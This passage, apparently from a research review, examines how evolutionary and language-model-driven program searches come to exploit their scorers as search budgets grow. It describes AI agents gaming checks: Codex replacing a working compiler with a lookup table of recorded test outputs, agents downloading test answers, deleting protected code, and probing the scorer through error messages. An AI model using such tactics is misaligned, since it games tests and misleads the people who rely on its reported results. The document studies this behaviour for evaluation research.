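additional discoveries ≈ a × log₂(machines)

where a is a constant for each benchmark. Each further vulnerability therefore multiplies the cost. If doubling the machines finds one more vulnerability, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines. Finding the same vulnerabilities again is much cheaper, because twice the machines do it in half the time.

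Böhme and Falk simulated these larger groups of machines, rather than running them, by dividing each recorded discovery time by the number of machines. The results for eight machines running for 45 minutes therefore come from the same data as those for one machine running for six hours. This method assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead.

The halved time for known vulnerabilities follows from the division used in the rescaling and would appear in any data. The logarithmic growth was actually observed, but only in longer runs on one machine, so it is not direct evidence about larger populations.

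The vulnerability count covers one known vulnerability in each of 25 programs, and LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so each further vulnerability on the curve comes from a different program. The curve therefore shows how widely the programs differ in difficulty. Coverage is the only evidence of progress within a single program.

The logarithm explains about 99 percent of the variation in the OSS-Fuzz data, but the budgets in those data span only a factor of eight. Over that range, a logarithm would fit a curve that grew as the 0.3 power of the budget about as well, but at a thousand times the budget that curve would give more than twice as many additional discoveries as the logarithm. The logarithm also fits one set of vulnerability counts well over a 256-fold range of budgets, which is stronger evidence for logarithmic growth.

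Even a curve that fits the early data well can predict later results poorly. For libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, coverage suddenly began to rise faster than the earlier trend. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two logarithmic phases with different slopes. Extrapolating from the first phase would have underestimated later coverage.

They explain this with the model of many exploits of unequal rarity, applied to vulnerabilities instead. In simulations with 1,000 possible discoveries of widely varying rarity, the total found grew logarithmically. The rule fails if there is only one possible discovery or if all are equally likely, so a scorer with a single loophole would not show the exponential rise in the search needed.

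The 20 repeats for each program in Google's test suite are a good model for exploit research because they show the share of runs that find a known flaw at each budget. All 20 runs found the vulnerability in the c-ares library within 20 seconds, but none found the one in lcms, a color-management library, within six hours. The lcms result is compatible with a discovery chance of up to 14 percent per six-hour run.

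### Later evidence on the cost of discovery

In a small trial with up to 32 fuzzers actually running in parallel, Böhme and Falk found that fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs scaled little better than fuzzers without coverage guidance. *UltraFuzz* (2020), by contrast, reports that an optimized system for sharing the work sped up by more than the increase in machines, which its developers say might challenge the exponential-cost rule. The way machines exchange candidates evidently matters as much as the number of machines.

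Long-term records are less smooth than the averages. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* plots discoveries for projects with more than 200 bugs, and many show long quiet periods followed by bursts. Some of this unevenness may come from changes to the software or from Google's practice of giving more machines to targets where fuzzing is making progress. Still, a quiet period is poor evidence that a search has found every bug.

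The rate of decline also depends on what does the searching. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the discovery rate after n attempts as

R = C × n^(−α)

where C is a constant and a larger α means a faster decline. If α is 1, total discoveries grow logarithmically, as in Böhme and Falk's data. The paper gives values of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers without coverage guidance, which means that the total levels off. For people competing for bug bounties, as a group, α is about 0.4. Their total grows as n^0.6, so ten times the attempts yield about four times the discoveries. A more inventive searcher can therefore keep finding flaws long after a simple one has nearly stopped, and a curve measured with one kind of search should not be used to predict another.

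Practical studies agree that returns diminish. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that spreading a search over many programs takes less effort per bug than searching a few deeply, although it may miss deeper bugs. *Raise or Check?* (2026) also counts unproductive effort. It simulated ways of assigning extra one-day fuzzing sessions to projects and checked them against records of real vulnerabilities. The most efficient strategy used about 92 sessions per vulnerability, and another used about 180.

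### Estimating what remains

Fuzzing researchers also estimate residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug after a search has found none. Böhme uses the chance that the next input reveals any new behavior as an upper bound on this risk, and this bound can become very small. In one of his examples, a fuzzer that had run for 100 hours needed about 50 million inputs to find the next new path through the program.

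Good-Turing estimates can be far too high, because many parts of a program always run together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th input enters a new branch and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code at once. By then, 1,021 pieces have been seen exactly once, so the usual formula gives 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual formula's.

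Selection causes an error in the opposite direction. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) show in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of reaching a given bug rises during a coverage-guided search, so estimators designed for independent inputs understate the risk.

The same bias would affect exploit searches. Suppose the chance of an exploit is one in a million per evaluation until the search finds an intermediate design, and one in 1,000 afterwards. After 10,000 evaluations without that design, the exploit would appear extremely rare, even though the search might be one step from making it 1,000 times more likely.

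### From faults to exploits

The fuzzing results apply only partly to optimizers, because a fuzzer looks for faults, while an optimizer comes across exploits while seeking a high score. In a fuzzer, an input that causes a crash gets no extra offspring unless it also reaches new code, whereas an exploit raises the score that selection acts on. If partial versions of the exploit also raise the score, selection steers the search toward the full exploit, and the search budget needed for discovery could grow much more slowly than in fuzzing.

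The search effort needed to find exploits could also rise faster than in fuzzing, because an optimizer may discard low-scoring candidates that would have led to an exploit, or settle on a legitimate solution. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a wide variety of inputs and has no legitimate solution to find. The exponential-cost rule is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit for exploit discovery. It is a better guide to deliberate searches for flaws in a scorer.

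Program repair is closer than fuzzing to exploit discovery in evolutionary search, because repair searches select on a proxy score and many of the false fixes are exploits. The repair counts show that exploits can greatly outnumber correct fixes and that better tests reduce the imbalance. However, the counts come from a single time limit, and GenProg's score was nearly flat, so it could guide selection only weakly. None of these studies combines fuzzing's repeated runs at many budgets with repair's proxy score and false fixes.

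## Experiments on search driven by language models

Recent experiments with language models come closer to that combination. Several record both a proxy score and a held-out score for the same programs as the search goes on.

### How a language model replaces mutation

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, uses a language model to alter programs, whereas GenProg alters them at random. AlphaEvolve puts one or more high-scoring programs from its archive in a prompt, and the model writes a changed version. Scoring and selection work as in other evolutionary searches.

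*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works on mathematical problems. Every evaluation has a fixed time limit, so total scoring time is proportional to the number of calls to the model. The number of calls is therefore a fair measure of the search budget.

A language model is trained on published code and is given the task description, so it can write in one step an exploit that random mutation, which uses no knowledge of the task, would have to assemble from many separate changes. Exploits may therefore appear early in the search. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that measures progress in a geometric procedure. Within the first few runs, the search found candidates that relied on a count of the objects created so far, which works as a clock and carries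 no information about the geometry.

A very small edit can create an exploit. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers used a similar open-source system, OpenEvolve, to evolve rules for discarding part of a language model's working memory. In two of four runs, the search deleted the few characters of code that limited the output to the top-ranked entries. The program then discarded nothing and scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the full memory. With the flaw fixed, the best scores in those runs were 68.2 and 27.0. The runs differed in population size and other settings, but two exploits in four runs are compatible with any underlying rate from 7 to 93 percent, so we can't infer the effect of population size from them.

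### Populations, trees and chains

Many searches that use language models have no population. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, distinguish systems that repeatedly edit one program from those that grow a tree of candidates and those that maintain a population. The systems in this section fall into these groups:

| System | Structure | How it continues |
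|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve, AIRA2 | Population | Samples parents, favoring high scores |
| AIDE | Tree | Usually improves the highest-scoring program, but can start a new draft or repair a bug |
| Autoresearch | Single chain | Edits one program and retains the best version so far |
| Linear | Single chain | Edits the latest version and returns the last one |

All except Linear select by proxy score, and in all of them new programs inherit from old ones. A tree can behave much like a chain. Srikanth and colleagues plotted one run of a basic version of AIDE in which nearly every program descended from a single draft. Most of the evidence on search steps comes from trees and chains, so it applies only indirectly to larger populations.

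### Kernels that were faster only in isolation

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by the four researchers who made SpecBench, measured hacking in a tree search. Zhao and colleagues later reprinted it as an appendix to SpecBench. They tested three language models, each with and without several forms of self-critique, and ran every combination of model, setting and task three times for 100 steps each.

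In the 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent tries to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The proxy is the kernel's speed in isolation, and the true objective is how fast a whole neural network trains with the new kernel inserted. Zhao and colleagues count a result as reward hacking if the new kernel is faster than the original in isolation but training fails or gets no faster. The ten ALE-Bench tasks are scheduling, packing and similar problems. Their proxy is the score on a limited set of test cases, and the true objective is the score on the full hidden set.

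By this definition, 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8 percent of ALE-Bench optimizations were reward hacking. These averages include the runs with self-critique, in which the agent reviewed its own history for signs of hacking. Without self-critique, the rates were 78.5 percent on KernelBench and 44.1 percent on ALE-Bench.

Neither rate measures the share of runs with an exploit as defined here. Some of the edits that Zhao and colleagues describe are clearly exploits, such as switching off gradient calculation, which is necessary for training but not for the isolated speed test. But a good kernel can also fail to speed up training measurably. If it accounts for 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed cuts training time by only 1 percent, which measurement noise could hide. On ALE-Bench, Zhao and colleagues equate reward hacking with overfitting to the visible cases.

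The self-critique results are also a reason for caution about small differences between settings. On KernelBench, triggering a critique after 15 percent of steps cut the rate to 61.5 percent, but the rate stayed at about 80 percent when the critique came after 10 or 20 percent. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would help, so some of the difference may be variation that the reported averages don't capture.

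### The rise from 26 to 58 percent

The workshop paper reports that the share of tasks with a misleading kernel rises from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100. Each task counts once at a given budget, so a run that finds one misleading kernel at step 8 and builds on it for 92 more steps is not counted 92 times.

It is less clear what the percentages measure. The abstract presents them as the percentage of reward hacking, while the main text presents them as the gap between success on the proxy and success on the real task. The two are related as follows:

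share with a proxy gain − share with a real gain = share with only a proxy gain − share with only a real gain

The gap equals the hacking rate only if every task with a real gain also shows a proxy gain. Otherwise it is smaller. The 57.8 percent figure is lower than the overall KernelBench rate of 73.8 percent, although both describe kernel tasks and the runs lasted 100 steps. If they covered the same runs and 57.8 percent were the gap, 16 percent of runs would have sped up training with a kernel that was no faster in isolation, which seems unlikely. The two figures may come from different sets of runs.

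On either reading, part of the rise may be built in. A task can count as hacked only after the search has found some proxy gain, and the best proxy score so far can only rise or stay level. The hacking rate is the product of two shares, which the following invented figures vary separately:

| | Step | Tasks with a proxy gain | Proxy gains with no real gain | Tasks counted as hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
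| Proxy gains become more common | 10 | 40% | 66% | 26% |
| | 100 | 88% | 66% | 58% |
| Proxy gains become less reliable | 10 | 88% | 30% | 26% |
| | 100 | 88% | 66% | 58% |

A proxy gain at step 100 is as trustworthy as one at step 10 in the upper case, but much less trustworthy in the lower case. Zhao and colleagues favor an explanation like the lower case, in which early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits. They do not report the hacking rate among tasks with a proxy gain, which would distinguish the two cases.

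Noise alone can produce the upper case. If each useless edit has a 2 percent chance of looking faster by luck, 18 percent of runs will show a proxy gain after 10 steps and 87 percent after 100. The share could still have fallen, because a task leaves the count if the search later finds a kernel that also speeds up training. Whatever the cause of the rise, someone who simply uses the result of each search will get a misleading success more often from longer searches.

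### Search steps in SpecBench

SpecBench applies the same idea to larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues combined three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with three search strategies (AIDE, Linear and Autoresearch). They report 2,046 runs in total, although their counts for the three agents add up to 1,912.

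Each step here is much larger than a mutation, because a coding agent with its own terminal works on a complete program and can run the visible tests as it goes. The number of steps therefore understates how often the agent uses the visible tests to guide its work.

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates at every step. They summarized it with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, and the 90th percentile, which the largest tenth of gaps exceed. The interquartile mean stayed above zero throughout. It was highest for OpenCode for most of the search, while Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that clearly grew in later steps. The 90th percentile remained high and often rose.

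The typical gap grew late in the search under the AIDE and Linear strategies but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. However, Autoresearch was not consistently safer, since with Codex it ended with the largest gap of the three. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Claude Code's gaps were 43 to 48 points under all three strategies.

As in the kernel study, a longer search raises the visible score and, with it, the largest possible gap. A program that passes 30 percent of the visible tests can have a gap of at most 30 points, whereas one that passes them all can have a gap of 100. This affects the worst tenth most. Comparing early and late programs with the same visible score would remove the effect. The persistence of the typical gap is easier to interpret. It means that, on these tasks, further search did not turn programs that pass the visible tests into programs that work.

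### The compiler that the search passed over

One SpecBench run shows how more search can leave the user worse off. Codex's task was to write a C compiler under AIDE's tree search. At one point the search had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones.

Codex later compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a compiler already on the machine, and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table that matches each test program to its recorded output. The "compiler" looks up its input in the table and produces code that prints the stored answer. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

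| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. If the run had ended before Codex wrote the table, the user would have received a compiler that worked some of the time. Autoresearch would also have chosen the table, since it keeps the program with the best visible score. Linear would have returned whichever program came last.

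A search without a language model could also build the table, because each stored answer passes one more test, so selection would reward adding answers one at a time. The language model made discovery much faster by writing the whole table at once.

This is one run, so it shows that a longer search can replace a legitimate solution with an exploit, but not how often this happens. Other AIDE runs on the compiler task had gaps of 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. Some runs with no gap had failed to produce a working program, so a small gap is not always a good result.

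### What the gap consists of

Most of SpecBench's gap comes from incomplete programs. When Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, because its grouping feature could not find columns that its joining feature had created. So a gap that grows with search steps is not evidence that exploits become more common.

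A compiler that no search had optimized against SpecBench gives a rough estimate of the gap to expect without exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line program under human supervision. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, so one that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points. The 14.5-point gap may be too low as a baseline, since 150 of the held-out tests come from the test suite that guided this compiler's development.

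Adding visible tests had mixed effects, which also suggests that the gap has several causes. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They conclude that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard. Weaker models' larger gaps fit this explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, but SpecBench's gap combines them.

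Task length and difficulty are separate variables from search budget, so the following results do not show that a longer search on the same task finds more exploits. In SpecBench, the 90th percentile of the gap grows by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates were low for tasks of one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found more hacking on harder tasks for most models.

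Zhao and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because they work for Weco AI, which develops AIDE and uses a version of it in production. This is a reason for caution about comparisons that favor AIDE, such as the finding that it had the best held-out score of the three strategies with Codex. It is a weaker objection to the main findings, because they include results unfavorable to AIDE: the lookup table came from an AIDE run, and AIDE's typical gap grew with search. The kernel study and SpecBench also come from the same four people, so they don't independently confirm each other.

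### Longer searches with a hidden scorer

The main evidence against a general decline comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The study ran Meta's evolutionary research agent on 30 machine-learning competitions for up to 72 hours, with one to eight parallel workers and three runs per task. It measured real performance as a percentile on each competition's leaderboard, where 100 is the top.

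One experiment compared two scoring methods. In the older method, each agent splits the data itself and reports its own score. In the new one, an outside program scores every candidate on the same hidden data.

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scorer, 8 workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Hidden scorer, 1 worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Hidden scorer, 8 workers, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
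| Agents report their own scores, 8 workers | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Real performance kept improving with more time and with more than one worker when the scorer was hidden, but it stopped improving after 24 hours when scores were self-reported. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also describe a decline after an early peak, but the drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard errors of about 4 points.

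They attribute the trouble to noise in the scores rather than overfitting. Their evidence is that choosing the final program by a separate hidden set, instead of by the score that had guided the search, made little difference. If the search had overfitted its scorer, choosing by the hidden set should have yielded clearly better programs.

This is good evidence against overfitting at these budgets, but it does not rule out exploits in the older method. The new method simultaneously fixed the data split, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw faulty scoring code under the old method that gave perfect scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. A candidate that wins through such a fault is an exploit even if no agent intended one.

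A hidden scorer also fails if the answers are available elsewhere. On a different set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, and a manual check raised concerns about five of them. In the worst case, the agent downloaded a public dataset containing the test answers and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. A held-out test cannot expose this exploit because the held-out score rises too. All these runs lasted about 72 hours, so they can't show how exploit discovery changes with budget.

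Access to the scorer's code can change results even when the search budget stays the same. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compared three program-search systems with and without this access, in three runs each. On a signal-processing task, access raised the visible score by 0.093 on average but the score on new kinds of signals by only 0.009. On a geometry task, access changed the score by less than 1 percent. The geometry scorer tests the one arrangement the user wants, so it has no sample of test cases to overfit.

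Selecting on hidden scores may reduce hacking as a search continues. Srikanth and colleagues let one agent rewrite the code of another for 99 attempts over eight days, keeping a rewrite only if the new agent's programs did better on hidden data. They then tested three of these agents on kernel tasks not used for selection. The original agent hacked in 55 percent of 38 kernel-network combinations, the best agent from the first half of the search in 39 percent, and the final agent in 32 percent. The total decline is about nine combinations. Even if all the measurements were independent, the 95 percent interval for the decline would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points.

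The cause of the decline is uncertain. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will score the work, which might be enough to change its behavior. These researchers also work for Weco AI, and all four of the kernel study's authors are among them.

Gains can shrink outside the search even with careful scoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved designs improved less on test measures than expected from their search scores. The researchers recommend several runs of increasing length, with more workers each time, and tracking measures that the search does not optimize.

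### Known loopholes at equal budgets

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on scorers with known loopholes. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or courts closed particular loopholes. A language model proposed strategies for each, and a simulator scored the outcomes. The prompts asked for a high score and did not mention loopholes. Every method could generate the same number of strategies.

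The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method had found, counting its distinct strategies in order of discovery.

| Method | First strategy | First 5 | First 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 34 | 46 | 52 | 54 |
| Repeated prompting | 32 | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| Evolutionary search | 43 | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 | 57 | 61 | 61 |

Evolutionary search started ahead of independent sampling, but inheritance gave it no consistent advantage in the total number of loopholes found. This may be because the model could already write many of the loopholes in a single attempt. On 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, evolutionary search found 52 percent and independent sampling found 44 percent. On the same regulations rewritten as rules of fictional worlds, the figures were 59 and 61 percent.

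The curves flatten quickly, but the columns give the number of strategies found, so they do not show how many attempts each discovery took. A language model classified whether each strategy matched a known loophole, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93 of 100 examples. In a separate model-based rating, evolution's strategies scored lower on feasibility than those from reinforcement learning, so some of evolution's matches may be loopholes that nobody could use in practice.

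Liu and colleagues varied the budget only for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters after each round. They extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five regulations. The best scores mostly leveled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing to the end. After each successful exploit, the team added a rule against it, so repeating an old exploit was no longer rewarded. Ordinary evolutionary search adds no such rules, so copies of one exploit can take over the population, and the number of distinct exploits could stop growing much sooner.

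## What audits of logged runs show

Some teams that run evolutionary search for other purposes log every program, score and model call. Researchers can later use these logs to calculate the share of all runs, including uneventful ones, in which an exploit scored highest. The teams did not set out to vary the exploit rate, so most of their audits give a rate at a single budget.

### Winners in 600 runs

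Oved and colleagues logged 600 runs to compare the costs of three search strategies: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each strategy 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 steps per run. Each step produced and scored one program, and the same language model wrote every program.

The team then checked how much of its task each winning program did. Where the logs did not record this, they went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score beat that of the best valid program so far. This took about six reruns per run instead of 200. The check misses any exploit that never took the lead, so the figures below are shares of winning programs and give only a lower limit on the share of runs with an exploit.

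| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winners that did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast: copying data between clouds cheaply | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM: serving language models | A server that answers 2 percent of requests | 22 of 120 |
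| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem: placing points so that no three form a small triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The other two validate each program's output themselves, and their winners contained no exploits. With the same model and number of steps, the share of winners that were exploits ranged from zero to 18 percent across tasks. These rates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 12 to 26 percent for PRISM and 0.5 to 7 percent for transaction scheduling.

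The best transaction program scored about 21,300, five times the best score from independent sampling. After the team removed the exploits, the best score was about 4,400, and AdaEvolve's lead over independent sampling shrank to 2 percent.

### An exploit that came early

The transaction exploit took little search to find. Oved and colleagues compared AdaEvolve with independent sampling twice, first with equal numbers of programs and then with equal numbers of tokens, and the ratio of best scores was 5.06 both times. AdaEvolve's forty full runs used about 260 million tokens, but the second comparison allowed them at most 48 million in total. A comparison that left out many of the runs would often miss the exploit and give a lower average ratio. The forty runs must therefore have shared the tokens almost equally, so the exploit appeared before its run had used a fifth of its tokens, and the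 rest of the run did not improve the score.

The team reports the timing of only that one winning exploit. The PRISM logs record how many requests each program served, so one could plot a full discovery curve for the 22 exploit winners, but the paper reports only the final count.

At the same 200 steps, all forty of EvoX's transaction winners were valid. EvoX changes its own selection rule as it runs, which might have helped, but luck is also a reasonable explanation. If three exploits were spread at random among 120 runs, a given group of forty would contain none of them 29 percent of the time. Forty runs without an exploit are also compatible with an exploit rate of up to 7 percent. EvoX did produce an exploit on another task, Cloudcast, where its top result was a program that misstated its price.

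The team repeated the three systems tasks with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 transaction winners they checked were valid, while three Cloudcast winners had incorrect reported prices. The difference between 3 in 120 and 0 in 118 is small enough to be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether inheritance helped the search find the transaction exploit. The 120 runs produced 24,000 programs and three exploit winners, or one per 8,000 programs. The team also drew 8,000 independent programs for this task. Unless the team had already removed exploits from this sample, none of these programs can have reached the exploit's score, because one that did would have brought the ratio close to 1. But at the same rate of one in 8,000, a sample of this size would have a 37 percent chance of containing no exploits, so independent draws could find the exploit as often as evolution did.

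### Equal steps are not equal budgets

Oved and colleagues calculated how many tokens a run had used by the time each program appeared. They combined two logs timestamped by the same clock, one listing every model call with its token count and the other listing every scored program with the time it appeared. For each program, they added up the tokens from all earlier calls. The total includes failed attempts and the extra calls that some strategies make to adjust the search, which a count of steps leaves out.

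| Strategy | Average tokens per step | Tokens for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 23,000 | 4.6 million |
| EvoX | 27,000 | 5.4 million |
| AdaEvolve | 34,000 | 6.8 million |

Suppose every strategy has a 1 percent chance of finding an exploit for each million tokens it uses. After 200 steps, 4.5 percent of OpenEvolve's runs and 6.6 percent of AdaEvolve's would have found one. A researcher who compared them by steps would conclude that AdaEvolve was almost 50 percent more prone to finding exploits, when the difference came only from its using more tokens.

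In the real transaction runs, this correction strengthens EvoX's record. EvoX used the most tokens on that task, about 7.5 million per run compared with 6.5 million for AdaEvolve and 6.6 million for OpenEvolve, so a smaller budget cannot explain why its winners were all valid.

Model calls also differ in size, so counting them does not solve the problem. Across the 15 pairs of task and strategy, tokens per step varied by a factor of 2.5 and tokens per call by a factor of 2.3. The bias is largest in comparisons with independent sampling. A fresh sample's prompt contains only the task description, so each sample uses 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and one evolutionary step uses about as many tokens as six samples. An experiment that gave both methods the same number of programs could find more exploits under evolution only because evolution used about six times as many tokens.

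Token count does not fully measure the chance to find an exploit, because a strategy that spends its tokens on long reasoning about a few programs gives the scorer fewer chances to accept a bad one. A study needs both the token count and the number of programs scored, which the logs usually contain.

### Long runs and large edits

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes an exploit that came much later. The team started three runs of 1,500 steps, but two stalled before saving any results. In the third, the best program at step 1,073 was genuine and scored 90.7. At step 1,264, the exploit replaced it, scoring 95.6 with a program that discarded nothing from the model's working memory. The team reports the earlier program as the run's result.

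If this run had stopped at step 1,200, its winner would have been genuine, so searching longer made the outcome worse. But only one run of this length was completed, and the same exploit also won two of the four 500-step runs described earlier, or two of seven counting three other 500-step runs in the paper. One win in one run and two in seven are too few to show whether the exploit's win rate rises, falls or stays the same with longer searches.

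The exploit deleted code marked off limits by comments in the program. OpenEvolve's standard prompt does not mention these comments, and the software accepts edits outside the permitted area. The team had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the limits.

The amount of a program that the model may change could affect how soon exploits appear. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three evolutionary systems on ten problems in computer systems research, running each combination of problem, system and model three times for 100 steps. They report that exploits were significantly more frequent, and subtler, when the model could rewrite the whole file instead of making small edits. In one case, the model deleted the variable that sets the GPU memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In another, the model left some of the data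 out of a Cloudcast broadcast, which cut the cost by 90 percent.

The finding is plausible because a rewrite can make several changes at once. But Cheng and colleagues give no counts for either kind of edit, so readers can't tell how large the increase was. They also expect small edits to leave protected code alone, which the cache run contradicts. Small edits protect the scorer only if the software rejects changes outside the permitted area.

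The model's ability and its access to files may also affect exploit rates. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, report that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates on a circle-packing task with a fixed token budget. Oved and colleagues found no exploits among the winners of 120 circle-packing runs. One likely reason is that the agents in the first study could read and change workspace files, including evaluation code, while the models in the second only wrote programs for a scorer to run.

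### What the later steps contribute

The later steps of a run may contain little that is new. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs of 100 steps each, from four systems on 16 tasks. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. The typical run found its best program about halfway through the budget on competitive programming problems and about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems.

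The median winning program was also only six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks. A typical winner would therefore not contain an exploit that needs twenty separate edits, although a language model can combine many changes in one edit. A run tries fewer new ideas, and builds on them less, than its number of steps suggests, so doubling the steps may fall well short of doubling the chance of finding an exploit.

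Pelleriti and colleagues did not count exploits, but their analysis of what raises scores points more towards overfitting. The most common type of edit was adjusting numerical constants. They tuned only the constants in 15 programs taken from partway through mathematical runs, using 24 evaluations for each program. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the final score of the full run they came from. For 30 combinations of a run and a programming problem, they also scored each new best program on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

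### Exploits that audits miss

An audit can count only the exploits that its checks detect, and those checks may need to be specific. In Cloudcast, the scorer calculates a plan's price from network data that the program returns, so rerunning the program repeats any false price. Oved and colleagues caught the false prices only by comparing the returned network with the original.

A score threshold is a much cruder check. While reading Cloudcast programs, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, noticed that some searched memory for the scorer's functions and tried to use them to test several plans and submit the best. Genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, and the suspect ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the team removed every result above 0.015, but they do not say how many.

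The score is 1 / (1 + cost), so the threshold removes plans that cost less than about $66, while the best genuine plans cost about $99. It would miss an exploit that reported a cost of $80 and remove a real breakthrough at $60. A plan chosen with the scorer's help might even be valid, since the score doesn't show whether the data arrived. If larger budgets mostly produced more mild exploits, like the $80 one, a count based on this threshold would show no increase.

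An audit with few findings is informative only about the types of behavior it covered. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, examined all 90 of their runs on two scheduling and packing tasks for attempts to get at the scorer or its hidden test cases. Error messages had revealed the scorer's location 120 times, but no program used it. Two runs used error messages to send calculated values back to the model, and three of the agents' experiments tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden cases. Zero successes in 90 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent for this type of exploit. The searches for suspicious code might have missed a program that used an arithmetic flaw in the scorer.

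The audit in *Evo-Bench* (2026) could also have missed unfamiliar exploits and left their scores in place. *Evo-Bench* used a coding agent to review every evolution run, focusing on three forms of cheating the researchers had already seen, and set the scores of affected trials to zero.

Some researchers fixed flaws in their scorers before the final runs, which lowers the counts further. Cheng and colleagues found that one load-balancing program had scored well by giving no weight to 97 percent of the components it was supposed to balance, so they changed the scorer to require at least one copy of each. Peng and colleagues replaced a set of equation-finding runs after an error message in one of them revealed the scorer's location. The new runs hid such messages and rejected programs that tried to open files. The published rates therefore describe scorers whose easiest flaws may already be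 gone, and the remaining exploits may take more search to find.

The researchers also did not choose the tasks at random. Oved and colleagues took their three systems tasks from a benchmark that Cheng's group assembled, and Cloudcast appears in three of these studies. Repeated reports of Cloudcast exploits are evidence about one weak scorer, and an average over the five tasks would not estimate how often evolutionary searches in general end in an exploit.

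### Spread by inheritance

In the transaction run where the 69 top-ranked programs all shared one exploit, over a third of all candidates had that exploit's score, much as the takeover model predicts. Counting candidates instead of runs would therefore greatly overstate how often search discovers exploits.

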